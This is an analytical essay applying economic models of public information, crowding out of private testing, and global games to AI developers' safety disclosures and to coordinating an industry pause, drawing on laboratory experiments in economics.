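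This is too much weight on private signals only if r is below r*. With r* = 0, the loss is 0.21 instead of the achievable 0.20, so the group wastes a little of the report's information. If society wants effort spread out as much as the laboratories do, r* equals r and the weights are right. Angeletos and Pavan show that this happens in a competitive market where producers choose how much to make before they know demand.

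When r is below r*, better private information can also do harm, which is impossible in Morris and Shin's model. Suppose matching is valuable, with r* = 0.8, but developers care only about being right, so r is 0. With a public report of precision 4 and no private tests, the loss is 0.05. Giving each developer a private test of precision 1 raises the loss to 0.07, because the developers respond to different results and their actions no longer match.

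### When a public report replaces private tests

The calculations so far assume that publishing a report doesn't change how much developers test. But testing is expensive, and a free report gives them less reason to do their own, an effect economists call crowding out.

Colombo and Femminis (2007), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition*, add a testing decision to Morris and Shin's model. An authority first sets the precision of its report. Each developer, knowing that precision, buys private precision at a price p per unit. The results then arrive and everyone acts. Developers buy until one more unit is no longer worth its price, which gives

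β = 1/√p − α/(1 − r).

Each unit of public precision therefore displaces 1/(1 − r) units of private precision. At r = 0.8, developers count only a fifth of the precision of their own tests, so each public unit displaces five private ones.

If p is 1/16, developers buy a precision of 4 when there is no card. Any card with a precision of 0.8 or more then ends all private testing.

| Precision of the card (α) | Expected squared miss if tests stay fixed | Private precision developers still buy | Expected squared miss if they choose how much to test | Total cost, including testing |
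|---|---|---|---|---|
| No card | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The last column adds developers' testing costs to their losses from poorly chosen safeguards, which equal the squared miss multiplied by 1 − r (here 0.2). By this measure, publishing the card with precision 1 is an improvement, lowering total cost from 0.30 to 0.20. Colombo and Femminis prove that a more precise report raises welfare for any r between 0 and 1, as long as public precision costs no more per unit than private precision.

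But the safeguards' typical miss doubles from 5 points to 10, and the whole gain comes from the money developers save on testing. Counting those savings as a gain is reasonable if the people who save the money also bear the risk. With a dangerous AI model, much of the risk falls on people who get none of the savings. If only the fit of the safeguards matters, the card needs a precision of 4 for publishing it to be as good as withholding it, compared with 2.4 when tests stay fixed.

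The theorem also depends on every unit of precision costing the same. *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2014) proves that more public precision is guaranteed to raise welfare only in that case. If each further unit costs more than the last, more public precision can lower welfare, as it can in the original model. Developers who cut back give up their most expensive tests first and have less reason to give up the cheaper ones, so crowding out is weaker and the savings that offset the harm are smaller.

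The range of harmful reports may still be small. If testing costs rise with the square of precision, harm requires r to be above 0.75 instead of 0.5. With these costs and r = 0.8, making a report slightly more precise lowers welfare only if the report is less than 4% as precise as private tests, compared with 12% when tests are fixed.

*Information Acquisition and Welfare* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2014) extends the analysis to a wide range of payoffs. According to Ui's summary, crowding out makes public information less valuable than it would be with fixed tests if and only if people acquire less private information than is socially best. In the beauty contest, developers may acquire too much private information, because part of each developer's gain from testing is an advantage over the others in a zero-sum contest. By the formulas in Ui's 2014 paper, they acquire too much whenever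 they give their own tests more than half the weight.

AI developers are more likely to test too little than too much, because a developer pays the full cost of a test while the benefit of discovering a danger goes largely to other people. If they do test too little, the formulas that hold testing fixed overstate the benefit of publication, though publication may still do more good than harm. In *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, slides on a draft of the 2014 paper, Szkup (2012) shows that more public precision still always helps groups that test too little if r exceeds r* by less than a critical amount.

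How people can acquire information matters too. Ui (2022), in *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, assumes that the cost of information is proportional to how much uncertainty it removes. If people want to match one another, a more precise public report then reduces their total information, public and private combined. Harm becomes possible at a lower r than with fixed tests. But publishing nothing is never the best policy in this model, because people who start out knowing very little spend too much on acquiring information. When r is above one half, the same report can lead to either continued testing or none, depending on what people expect one another to do.

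Real people may not respond as these models predict. In a laboratory experiment by Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (*Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*), participants guessed the color of a jar from four free draws and could pay for five more. Whether free information displaced paid information depended on timing. Aoyagi's *The Crowding-In Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* shows that public information about an asset's value can instead encourage traders to do more research of their own.

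### Could a developer's report discourage outside evaluators?

The models describe people who test for their own use. Applying them to outside evaluators such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute is a plausible inference, because an evaluator with a limited budget has less reason to repeat a test when a credible result is already public.

Suppose five evaluators would each test a new model with precision 4, and each cares only about being right (r = 0). If each extra unit of precision takes the same effort, every unit of precision in a public report reduces each evaluator's own testing by one unit. If the developer publishes a report of precision 4, all five stop testing. Each evaluator is as well informed as it would have been from its own test, so none of them notices a loss. But the developer's report is typically off by 5 points, while the average of five independent tests would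 typically have been off by 2.2. There are also no independent tests left to reveal a mistake in the developer's report.

Evaluators whose purpose is to check developers may respond differently. A surprising claim in a system card gives them something specific to test, and a detailed account of the developer's methods makes testing easier. The most likely result may be fewer routine repetitions and more checks on disputed claims. A vague but reassuring report would be the worst kind for this purpose, because it makes testing seem less necessary without making it easier.

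Delaying the developer's report until outside evaluators finish may not stop it from discouraging their testing. In Colombo and Femminis's model, people cut back on testing once they know how precise the public report will be, before they read it. A law that guarantees a report with every new AI model could likewise lead evaluators to plan less testing. Funding outside tests in advance, whatever the developer is expected to publish, would address this more directly.

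## How a public report tips decisions that work only if enough others join

Developers can adjust safeguards and testing by degrees, but tipping applies to yes-or-no decisions that work only if enough others make the same choice. For example, a depositor who leaves money in a bank while others withdraw theirs may find none left. For AI developers, the most important such decision is whether to join a pause.

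In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", acknowledged that competitive pressure stops any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the growing support for a slowdown to disclosures that Anthropic and OpenAI had made since April, ending with the break-in at Hugging Face. Many signatories may have been worried already, but after the disclosures each of them also knew that people at the other companies had seen the same evidence.

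### Two outcomes that both justify themselves

Suppose a pause holds if the share of developers that join is at least θ. The true state is now this required share, so if θ = 0.45, the pause holds when at least 45% join. Joining lowers a developer's payoff by c, and a pause that holds adds 1 to the payoff of each developer in it. A developer that joins therefore gets 1 − c if the pause holds and −c if it collapses. A developer that stays out gets 0.

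If everyone knows that θ is 0.45, and knows that everyone else knows, two outcomes are possible. If developers expect the others to join, they join too, and the pause holds. If they expect the others to stay out, they stay out too, because they would only lose c by joining, and the pause fails. Either expectation would prove correct, and the evidence favors neither.

This happens whenever θ is above 0 and no higher than 1. The pause holds whatever developers do if θ is lower, and fails even if they all join if θ is higher, perhaps because somebody outside the group would carry on. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) describes the same three zones for a government defending a fixed exchange rate. Some currencies will fall anyway, some are safe, and those in between are "ripe for attack" because they fall only if enough speculators sell.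 Several European currencies had been ripe for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and a theory with two self-fulfilling outcomes can't explain why speculators attacked when they did.

### Why small private errors leave only one outcome

Dropping the assumption that everyone knows θ exactly resolves the problem. In a global game, chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with its own small error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) introduced global games and showed that, with two players and two actions, vanishingly small errors are enough to determine which outcome occurs.

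*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through an example that carries over easily to AI. Two developers are each deciding whether to pause. Pausing is worth v to a developer if the other pauses too, and v − 1 if the other carries on. Carrying on is worth 0. If both know v exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, they may both pause or both carry on.

Now suppose each developer estimates v with an independent error that is typically 0.1. A developer whose estimate is below 0 will carry on regardless. One whose estimate is 0.05 would prefer to pause if the other did, but the 36% chance that the other's estimate is below 0 is enough to make pausing too risky, so it carries on too. The same reasoning rules out pausing for any estimate below 0.15. Once both developers realize this, neither will pause on an estimate below 0.25, and repeating the reasoning raises that cutoff to 0.31, then 0.36,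 and so on towards 0.5.

The same reasoning can start from 1, above which a developer pauses whatever the other does, and work downwards. It also stops at 0.5, so the only rule left is for a developer to pause if its estimate is above 0.5. Smaller errors mean more rounds of reasoning but give the same threshold.

With many developers there is a shortcut. Morris and Shin show that a developer right on the dividing line should treat every possible share of joiners as equally likely. In the pause game, its chance of seeing a share of at least θ is then 1 − θ, and joining breaks even when that chance equals c. The pause therefore holds when θ is below 1 − c. (The 1998 paper put the tipping point for currencies in the wrong place, and the survey gives the corrected version.)

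If c is 0.5, a pause that needs 45% of developers holds and one that needs 70% fails. That failure is a loss to the developers, since all of them would gain if they all joined. Heinemann and Illing (2000) prove in *Speculative Attacks* that the single outcome does not require a particular bell curve of errors and remains under some uncertainty about how others will behave.

### What a public report does to the tipping point

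*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) sets out a version of this game with a public report. The report's estimate of θ is y, with precision α, and each developer's own estimate has precision β.

Each developer joins if its own estimate is below some line, x*. Two conditions fix where the line falls. At the tipping point, θ*, the share of developers with estimates below the line must be exactly the share needed:

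Φ(√β(x* − θ*)) = θ*,

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a distance into a probability. And a developer whose own estimate is exactly x*, having also read the report, must give the pause a chance c of holding. Combining the two conditions gives

α(θ* − y) − √β Φ⁻¹(θ*) = √(α + β) Φ⁻¹(c).

The pause holds if the true θ is below θ*. Without a report, α is 0 and the equation reduces to θ* = 1 − c.

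Suppose c is 0.5 and α and β are both 1. The cutoff rises from 0.50 to about 0.63 if the report puts θ at 0.3, and falls to about 0.37 if it puts θ at 0.7. If the true θ is 0.45, 69% of developers join after a report of 0.3, which is more than enough, but only 34% join after a report of 0.7, and the pause fails. The developers, the danger and the share needed are the same in both cases, so the report's error alone decides the outcome.

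A precision of 1 is unrealistically low here, because it means that estimates of the share are typically off by 100 percentage points. But when c is 0.5, the cutoff depends only on y and the ratio α/√β, so the same result can occur with much more precise information.

| Typical error of the report | Typical error of a developer's own estimate | α/√β | Cutoff if the report puts θ at 0.3 | Cutoff if the report puts θ at 0.7 |
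|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | Any | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 points | 100 points | 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 20 points | 4 points | 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 20 points | 10 points | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10 points | 10 points | 10 | 0.00, 0.22 or 1.00 | 0.00, 0.78 or 1.00 |

In the third row, developers already know so much that the report carries only 4% of the weight in their estimates. When the true θ is 0.45, a typical developer estimates 0.44 after one report and 0.46 after the other. Yet nearly all developers join after the first report, and only about 1% join after the second.

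Morris and Shin call this the publicity multiplier. In the third row, if the report rises by 10 points from 0.5, a developer's own estimate would have to be 0.4 points lower to leave its view of θ unchanged. The estimate would have to be about 7 points lower to leave the developer equally willing to join, because the developer expects the report to have discouraged everyone else. The multiplier is the ratio of the two, about 18.

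Whether this makes publication harmful depends on how close the group is to the tipping point, because a noisy report mostly changes outcomes that were already close. If the true θ is 0.45, the pause would hold without a report. With the third row's errors, the report has about a one in four chance of coming out above 0.58 and breaking the pause. If the true θ is 0.55, the pause would fail without a report, and the report has the same one in four chance of saving it. At a true θ of 0.3, the chance that the report breaks the pause is less than one in 200.

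### More precise reports bring back self-fulfilling outcomes

In the beauty contest, publishing a sufficiently precise report solved the problem. In the pause game it can create a different one. Angeletos and Werning give the condition for a single cutoff, whatever the report turns out to be:

α/√β ≤ √(2π), or about 2.5.

With α = 4, β = 1, c = 0.5 and a report of 0.5, the ratio is 4 and three cutoffs solve the equation, near 0.03, 0.50 and 0.97. The middle one is unstable because a small rise in the others' willingness to join would raise each developer's own willingness by more. The other two are self-fulfilling. Almost any pause holds if developers expect one another to join, and almost none does if they expect one another not to. At this precision, there is more than one cutoff when the report falls between about 0.41 and 0.59. A report outside that range favors one outcome strongly enough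 to leave a single cutoff.

Private information keeps developers uncertain about one another, and that uncertainty leaves only one possible outcome. A precise public report removes it. To preserve the single outcome, the precision of developers' own estimates has to rise with the square of the report's precision. Their estimates can typically be off by up to 10 points if the report is typically off by 20, but by only 2.5 points if the report is typically off by 10. When both are typically off by 10 points, as in the table's last row, any report between about 0.21 and 0.79 leaves more than one outcome possible.

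Better private tests may not help, either, if developers can watch what others do. Angeletos and Werning study models in which people see a market price or a noisy measure of how many others have acted. When people have better private information, the price or measure becomes more informative, so public information becomes more precise too. In their main model, several outcomes are always possible once the noise is small enough. Share prices and developers' public statements about one another's plans might have the same effect when developers are deciding whether to pause.

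Repetition has a similar effect. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2004) show in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change* that several outcomes can become possible again when people have more than one chance to act, because everyone learns from the status quo's survival of an earlier attempt. If a pause collapsed in public, developers would learn that θ was higher than they had hoped.

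An open outcome can help someone who wants a pause. With private information alone and c at 0.5, a pause that needs 70% of developers can't hold. If a precise report makes that requirement common knowledge, the pause can hold, provided developers expect it to. The report therefore has to come with something that creates this expectation, such as a start date or a public list of who has agreed. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, would create it in advance. When a model failed dangerous-capability evaluations, its developer would pause certain work, and the other developers would be told of the failure and pause related work too. A game-theoretic analysis from RAND reaches a compatible conclusion, that incentives will favor acceleration until coordination rests on "a common knowledge of the global risks".

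### When tipping is good and when it is bad

The same equation describes a needed pause and a pointless bank run. Angeletos and Werning note that setting the payoff from staying out to zero doesn't change what people do, though it matters a good deal for whether they end up better off. We therefore need information from outside the model to judge whether tipping these decisions does good or harm.

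Morris and Shin give an example of each kind. Firms may be unwilling to invest in a run-down neighborhood until others do, so one well-publicized investment can start a recovery that everyone wanted. In a bank run, depositors who don't need their money yet withdraw it because they expect others to, though they would all do better if everyone waited.

A warning that starts a pause belongs with the first example if the danger is real, the pause gives developers time to reduce it, and no one outside the pause can take over the dangerous work. Such a warning usually lowers c as well as changing beliefs about θ. If developers learn that carrying on is more dangerous than they thought, they give up less by joining, relative to what joining achieves. With private signals only, lowering c from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7.

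Harmful tipping is easier to imagine among customers. Suppose an incident report names one supplier of AI models for a flaw that rival models share, but nobody has tested the rivals for it. Each customer may think the flaw tolerable but worry that the supplier will cut support if the others leave. So they all leave, pay to switch, and end up no safer. An evaluator could reduce this risk by testing several suppliers' models and publishing the results together.

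Public information can also stop a bad run, and in such cases confidential warnings may be worse than public ones. In the 1998 paper, a "grain of doubt" about what others believe is enough to bring down a currency that everyone knows to be sound. Morris and Shin therefore recommend a prominent announcement, so that everyone can see that everyone else has received it. They think the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue of the Mexican peso worked more because it was so public than because it was so large.

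### Is a pause really this kind of game?

No published work appears to apply global games to AI safety disclosures. The closest formal treatment, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), is about how a warning affects a rival's research. Applying the results on currencies and banks to AI is therefore an inference that assumes developers prefer to join a pause once they are confident it will hold.

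Axios calls the laboratories' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does best by carrying on while the others pause. Even a developer certain that the others would pause would not join them. A LessWrong post, *Why I think pause is impossible*, argues that pausing is irrational for a self-preserving actor however dangerous superintelligence might be. If so, no report about θ could tip a developer's decision. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, on the same forum, argues that pausing can be worthwhile if the other side pauses too.

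Both can be right, depending on the level of danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game with two developers that are each either always safe or always unsafe. A safe developer expects 59 points against a safe rival and 5.4 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer expects 121.6 points against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one, with both figures multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster.

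If the risk of disaster is 40%, a developer with a safe rival gets 73 points for being unsafe and 59 for being safe. Both developers therefore end up unsafe with 41 points each, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 70%, being unsafe against a safe rival is worth only 36 points, so two safe developers both stay safe. But two unsafe developers also stay unsafe, because each gets 20 points and would get only 5.4 by becoming safe alone. Both outcomes are possible for any risk between 51.5% and 92.1%. Above that range, both developers end up safe.

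So a credible warning could turn an inescapable dilemma into a coordination problem, which developers would still need common knowledge to solve. These thresholds depend on invented payoffs. A real developer that thought the risk was far below 50% might still prefer a pause if it cared about harm to others.

Verification matters for the same reason. A letter published in September by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could check. A laboratory gains little by cheating if it expects to be caught quickly and expects its rivals to return to their earlier pace. Its decision then depends more on whether enough others will join, and a public report can tip decisions of that kind.

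### A few developers of unequal size

The pause game has so far had many equal developers. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common view that stopping an AI race is hopelessly difficult. Grace points out that four of the people apparently caught in the race say that AI poses a huge risk.

A pause is somewhat easier to coordinate among a few developers, but it is still hard if all of them must join. By Morris and Shin's rule, a developer in a group of four that is undecided between joining and staying out considers it equally likely that 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the others will join. If three developers are enough for a pause, this developer needs at least two others, so it joins when c is below 0.5. If all four must join, c has to be below 0.25, so a successful pause must be worth more than four times what the developer gives up by joining.

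When developers differ in size, one of them can matter more than the report. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, add a group that always joins. If it makes up a share s of the total, and everyone else knows this and has only private signals, the cutoff becomes

s + (1 − s)(1 − c).

Suppose c is 0.6, so that without any commitments a pause holds only if θ is below 0.40. If participation is measured by computing power and a developer with 30% of the industry's total commits to pausing, the cutoff rises to 0.58. If the same developer announces that it will never pause, the cutoff falls to 0.28. One company's promise can therefore determine whether a pause that needs half the industry succeeds. The promise must be credible and public, because it works by changing what the other developers expect one another to do.

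*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel et al., 2026) models when a front-runner would keep to a moratorium on superintelligence instead of racing on alone. In its formula, the front-runner gains less from breaking the moratorium if it would probably have won anyway, or if racing makes a catastrophe much more likely. The largest developer therefore isn't necessarily the hardest to persuade. But a front-runner might become less willing to pause if it learns from a rival's disclosure that its lead has shrunk.

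Outcomes are also harder to predict when the players are unequal. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that very small errors in players' private information still leave a single outcome for any number of players and actions, but that outcome can depend on the fine details of the errors. In a currency model that Morris and Shin describe, with one large trader and many small ones, the outcome depends on whether the large trader or the small ones are better informed. An outsider who doesn't know how good each developer's private tests are may therefore be unable to predict which way a report will tip the developers' decisions.

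Developers and campaigners also have the most reason to slant what they publish when the group is near the tipping point. In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's model, a government and its opponents can both spend resources to shift what citizens believe about the government's strength, and citizens take what they hear at face value. Neither side spends anything when the government is very strong or very weak. When the government is on the brink of collapse, it gives up on propaganda, but its opponents still find exaggeration worthwhile. In the case of a pause, the race corresponds to the government, and those who want to stop it correspond to the opponents. Readers therefore have the most reason to be careful with a claim that a pause is nearly within reach when it comes from someone who wants one.

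## How people use public signals in laboratory experiments

The models described so far assume that people reason about one another without limit and expect everyone else to do the same. Economists have tested this assumption by paying students to play the games in these models. The students knew how noisy their signals were and how their choices affected their pay, so the experimenters could compare those choices with the models' exact predictions.

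### Does public information make joint action less predictable?

In the pause game, a precise public report can leave two self-fulfilling outcomes possible, and no one can tell beforehand which will occur. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested for this in a game modelled on currency attacks, in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. Their earlier account, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), gives the details.

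The 345 students, in Frankfurt and Barcelona, played in groups of 15. Each chose between a sure payoff of 20 or 50 points and a risky action, which paid Y points if enough of the group took it and nothing otherwise. When Y was higher, the reward was larger and fewer students had to take the risky action for it to pay. When Y was 40, for example, 6 of the 15 students had to take it in some sessions and 10 in others. In 13 sessions, every student saw the exact value of Y. In the other 12, each student saw only a private estimate that could be off by up to 10 points.

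Nearly all the students used a threshold, taking the risk only when Y, or their estimate of it, was high enough. When everyone saw Y, a group could in theory settle on any of a wide range of thresholds, but the outcomes were no harder to predict. Each session had two halves with different sure payoffs. With public information, a single value of Y separated the failures from the successes in 24 of 26 halves. With private information, it did so in only 9 of 24, partly because random errors in the estimates could decide a close case. The 2004 paper concludes that outcomes were about equally predictable in both conditions.

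Public information did lower the threshold for successful joint action. The threshold was about 2.5 points lower in groups that saw Y, which made success about 3 percentage points more likely, and those groups earned more. More frequent success hurts the central bank in the currency story, but it would help developers who would all gain from a pause.

The theory predicted the direction of changes better than their size. When groups had private information, the higher hurdle and a sure payoff of 20, the predicted threshold was 41.8 and their average was 44.2. When the sure payoff rose to 50, the predicted threshold rose to 66.0 but the groups averaged only 54.7, which means they were much more willing to take the risk than the theory implied.

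No group in this experiment had both a noisy public report and private estimates, so the experiment can't show how much an error in a public report would sway a group. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, note that Cornand ran an attack game in which students had both kinds of signal and gave more weight to the public one.

The groups also had a lot of practice. In the first round, only about 11 of the 15 students followed a sensible threshold, and developers considering their first joint pause would be in a position more like that round than the last. Groups that started with the sure payoff of 50, where success required fewer people, later took the risk at values of Y about 5 points lower than groups that started with 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that the earlier success may have made students trust one another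 more. If so, developers that had already kept a modest joint commitment might find it easier to agree on a pause.

### What noise does to willingness to join

Szkup and Trevino varied the precision of private signals in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*. In their experiment, 202 students at New York University played in pairs for 50 rounds. The risky action cost 18 points and paid θ points if both players took it or if θ was at least 100. Both players therefore gained by taking it together whenever θ was above 18.

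| Typical error of private signals | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (both see θ) | More than one possible | 22.1 |
| 1 point | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 10 points | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 points | 18.7 | 35.8 |

Noisier signals made these players more cautious, although the theory predicted they would become bolder. When both players saw θ exactly, more than three quarters of them set their threshold at 18, the best level for the pair. When signals were typically off by only 1 point, players earned 34.5 points a round on average, compared with the 23.6 the theory predicted.

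Further sessions, in which students also stated their beliefs, suggest why. Students with precise signals were too optimistic that their partner would take the risk, and those with noisy signals were too pessimistic. They seem to have treated uncertainty about θ as a reason to doubt that their partner would take the risk. If developers do the same, a vague warning could weaken support for a pause even when each developer privately thinks a pause is justified.

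That is an extrapolation from pairs of students with private signals, and pairs find it easier to act together than larger groups do. In older experiments that Heinemann and colleagues review, pairs reached the best joint outcome even in unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 reached it only after succeeding at something easier. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, also found that in games with unequal players, the theory's predictions did less well than a simpler rule, by which each player treats every possible share of joiners as equally likely.

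Szkup and Trevino's results departed even further from theory when students chose how precise their own signals would be. In a newer experiment, *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (2025), they compared a game of this kind with the same task done alone. Students acquired too much information in both settings, but gave their private information too much weight only when playing against someone else. The models of crowding out assume that people acquire the amount of information that is best for them, so the models' estimates of how much private testing a public report displaces may be wrong.

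### How much weight people give a public signal

Cornand and Heinemann built a two-player version of Morris and Shin's beauty contest. In each round, a computer drew a number θ between 50 and 450. Each player received a private signal, and both saw the same public one. Either signal could be off by up to 10, so a player who cared only about θ should have weighted them equally. Each player then chose a number and lost points for its squared distance from θ and from their partner's choice. The experimenters set r by changing how many points players lost for each distance.

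The experiment began with 288 students in Strasbourg. The researchers later added six sessions with r at 0.75 and published the final version in 2014. *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015) reports the average weights that participants put on the private signal. The table shows the remaining weight, which they put on the public signal.

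| Coordination motive (r) | Statistically correct weight | Observed weight | Weight after two steps of reasoning | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

When matching didn't matter, students weighted the signals almost optimally. As matching became more important, they put more weight on the public signal, as Morris and Shin predicted, but less than they would in equilibrium. Even at r = 1, when only matching counted, they gave about a quarter of the weight to private signals, which could only make their choices differ.

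### Why a few steps of reasoning make publication safer

The equilibrium weight assumes an endless chain of guesses about other people's guesses, but most people seem to stop early. In the scheme that Cornand and Heinemann use, a level-1 player chooses their best estimate of θ. A level-2 player expects everyone else to do that and chooses the best response. A level-3 player expects everyone else to be at level 2, and so on.

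Using the best-reply rule from the original model, a player who takes k steps gives the public signal a weight of

α/(α + β) × (1 + s + s² + … + sᵏ⁻¹), where s = rβ/(α + β).

In the running example, with r = 0.8, β = 4 and a system card of precision α = 1, the statistically correct weight on the card is 0.20 and s is 0.64. The card's weight is 0.20 at level 1, 0.33 at level 2 and 0.41 at level 3, and it approaches the equilibrium weight of 0.56 at higher levels.

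Publishing a card is worse than publishing nothing only if developers give it more than twice its statistically correct weight. If they give the card a weight of w, their expected loss is w²/α + (1 − w)²/β. Without the card, it is 1/β. The two losses are equal when w is 2α/(α + β), which is twice the correct weight. Level-2 readers never give the card that much weight, because they multiply the correct weight by 1 + s, and s is always below 1.

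Cornand and Heinemann prove a stronger result for the original beauty contest. If everyone reasons at level 1 or 2, making a public report more precise always raises welfare. At level 3, it can lower welfare, but publishing the report can be worse than publishing nothing only if private signals are more than 1.6 times as precise as the report.

They conclude that when people behave as the laboratory subjects did, a public signal that is more precise than private ones can't reduce welfare, with one exception. The exception, from a model by James and Lawler, is a policymaker whose own actions are perfect substitutes for private ones. An agency would fit this description if it could patch a flaw in every affected system as well as the developers could. It would do best to act on its own evidence without publishing it and leave developers to act on theirs. If it published the evidence, developers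 would rely more on the agency's findings and less on their own tests, and the combined response would make too little use of what only the developers knew. Few agencies could take over developers' safety work so completely.

Svensson had already shown that publishing a report at least as precise as private signals is no worse for welfare than silence, even in equilibrium. When players' reasoning is limited, this also holds for noisier reports. But when society benefits from people matching each other's actions, level-2 players rely too much on their own tests. More precise private tests can then reduce welfare, contrary to the usual advice.

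People varied widely around these averages. At r = 0.75, about 27% of students gave the public signal at least its equilibrium weight, while others gave it less than half of the total weight. Cornand and Heinemann calculated the effects of more precise public information in a population with the mixtures of behaviour they had observed, and it helped in every case they checked. This result depended partly on including students whose weights fitted no level of reasoning. Without them, more precise public information could do harm when r was above 0.75 and private signals were more than 20 times as precise as the public one.

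Short chains of reasoning are only part of the explanation. When Cornand and Heinemann asked students what their partners believed, the students underestimated how much the public signal revealed about those beliefs. Inattention may also matter. In *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019), participants chose how much attention to give each source. They reacted less to public disclosures than theory predicts, because of both inattention and limited reasoning.

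Public signals can also have more influence than theory predicts. In an experiment on persuasion, Ziegler found that public messages worked best when receivers wanted to act alike, as expected. But when receivers wanted to act differently from one another, public messages were as persuasive as private ones, although theory predicted they would be less so. Organizations that divide up safety research may also want to act differently from one another.

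### Blurring the signal, or showing it to fewer people

Baeriswyl and Cornand (2011), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks’ disclosures*, tested two ways to weaken a public signal's influence. They had 126 students play a game in groups of seven, with r at 0.85. In one version, everyone saw the public signal. In another, only five of the seven did. In a third, everyone saw it, but the computer added a separate random error to each student's copy. In six of the 18 groups, the public signal was less than half as precise as the private ones.

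| Public signal | Who saw it | Observed average weight | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| As precise as private signals | Everyone | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| As precise as private signals | Five of seven | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| As precise as private signals | Everyone, blurred | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Less precise | Everyone | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Less precise | Five of seven | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Less precise | Everyone, blurred | 0.47 | 0.43 |

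Baeriswyl and Cornand (2014) conclude in *Reducing Overreaction to Central Banks' Disclosures* that both methods reduced overreaction, but by less than theory predicts. With equally precise signals, the average weight should have fallen by about 0.37 but fell by about 0.2, mainly because students had overreacted less than predicted to begin with.

Showing the signal to fewer people hardly changed the behaviour of those who saw it. The average weight on the signal was 0.48 across all seven students, but two of them didn't see it, so the five who did gave it a weight of about 0.67. That is almost the same as when everyone had it, so almost all of the fall in the average came from the two who didn't see it. In theory, the five should have cut the signal's weight from 0.87 to 0.70, because they knew that two of the others couldn't respond to it. A developer that briefs only some of its rivals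 shouldn't expect those rivals to discount the briefing because others missed it.

Blurring here means giving each reader a slightly different message, so their errors partly cancel. A vague system card does not do this if everyone reads it the same way.

The experiment shows how the methods affect behaviour but not whether they are worth using. Its payoffs rewarded matching for its own sake, so both methods lowered students' earnings even in theory.

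### The running example with observed weights

In the table of equally precise signals, students at r = 0.75 moved about 53% of the way from the statistically correct weight to the equilibrium weight. In Baeriswyl and Cornand's experiment, where the public signal was noisier, students moved 82% of the way from a correct weight of 0.40 to the equilibrium weight. Applying these fractions to the running example roughly suggests how real readers might use the card.

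| How developers weigh the card | Weight on the card | Expected loss | Typical miss in safeguards, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card | – | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| Statistically correct | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Two steps of reasoning | 0.33 | 0.22 | 4.7 |
| Like students with equally precise signals | 0.39 | 0.24 | 4.9 |
| Like students with a noisier public signal | 0.49 | 0.31 | 5.5 |
| Equilibrium | 0.56 | 0.36 | 6.0 |

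The card clearly does harm in equilibrium, but it is very slightly better than no card with the weight from Cornand and Heinemann. It still does harm with the weight from Baeriswyl and Cornand. The second comparison is closer to the example, because the card is only a quarter as precise as the developers' tests.

That figure comes from only six groups, but a later experiment by the same pair points the same way. Cornand and Heinemann report that students who received signals of different precision gave too much weight to the less precise one when estimating θ. If the public signal is the noisier one, this mistake increases its weight and can cancel the effect of limited reasoning. In one treatment, the researchers couldn't distinguish students' behaviour from equilibrium. Limited reasoning therefore protects least when a public report is noisier than private tests, which is when protection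 is most needed.

### Simulated AI races

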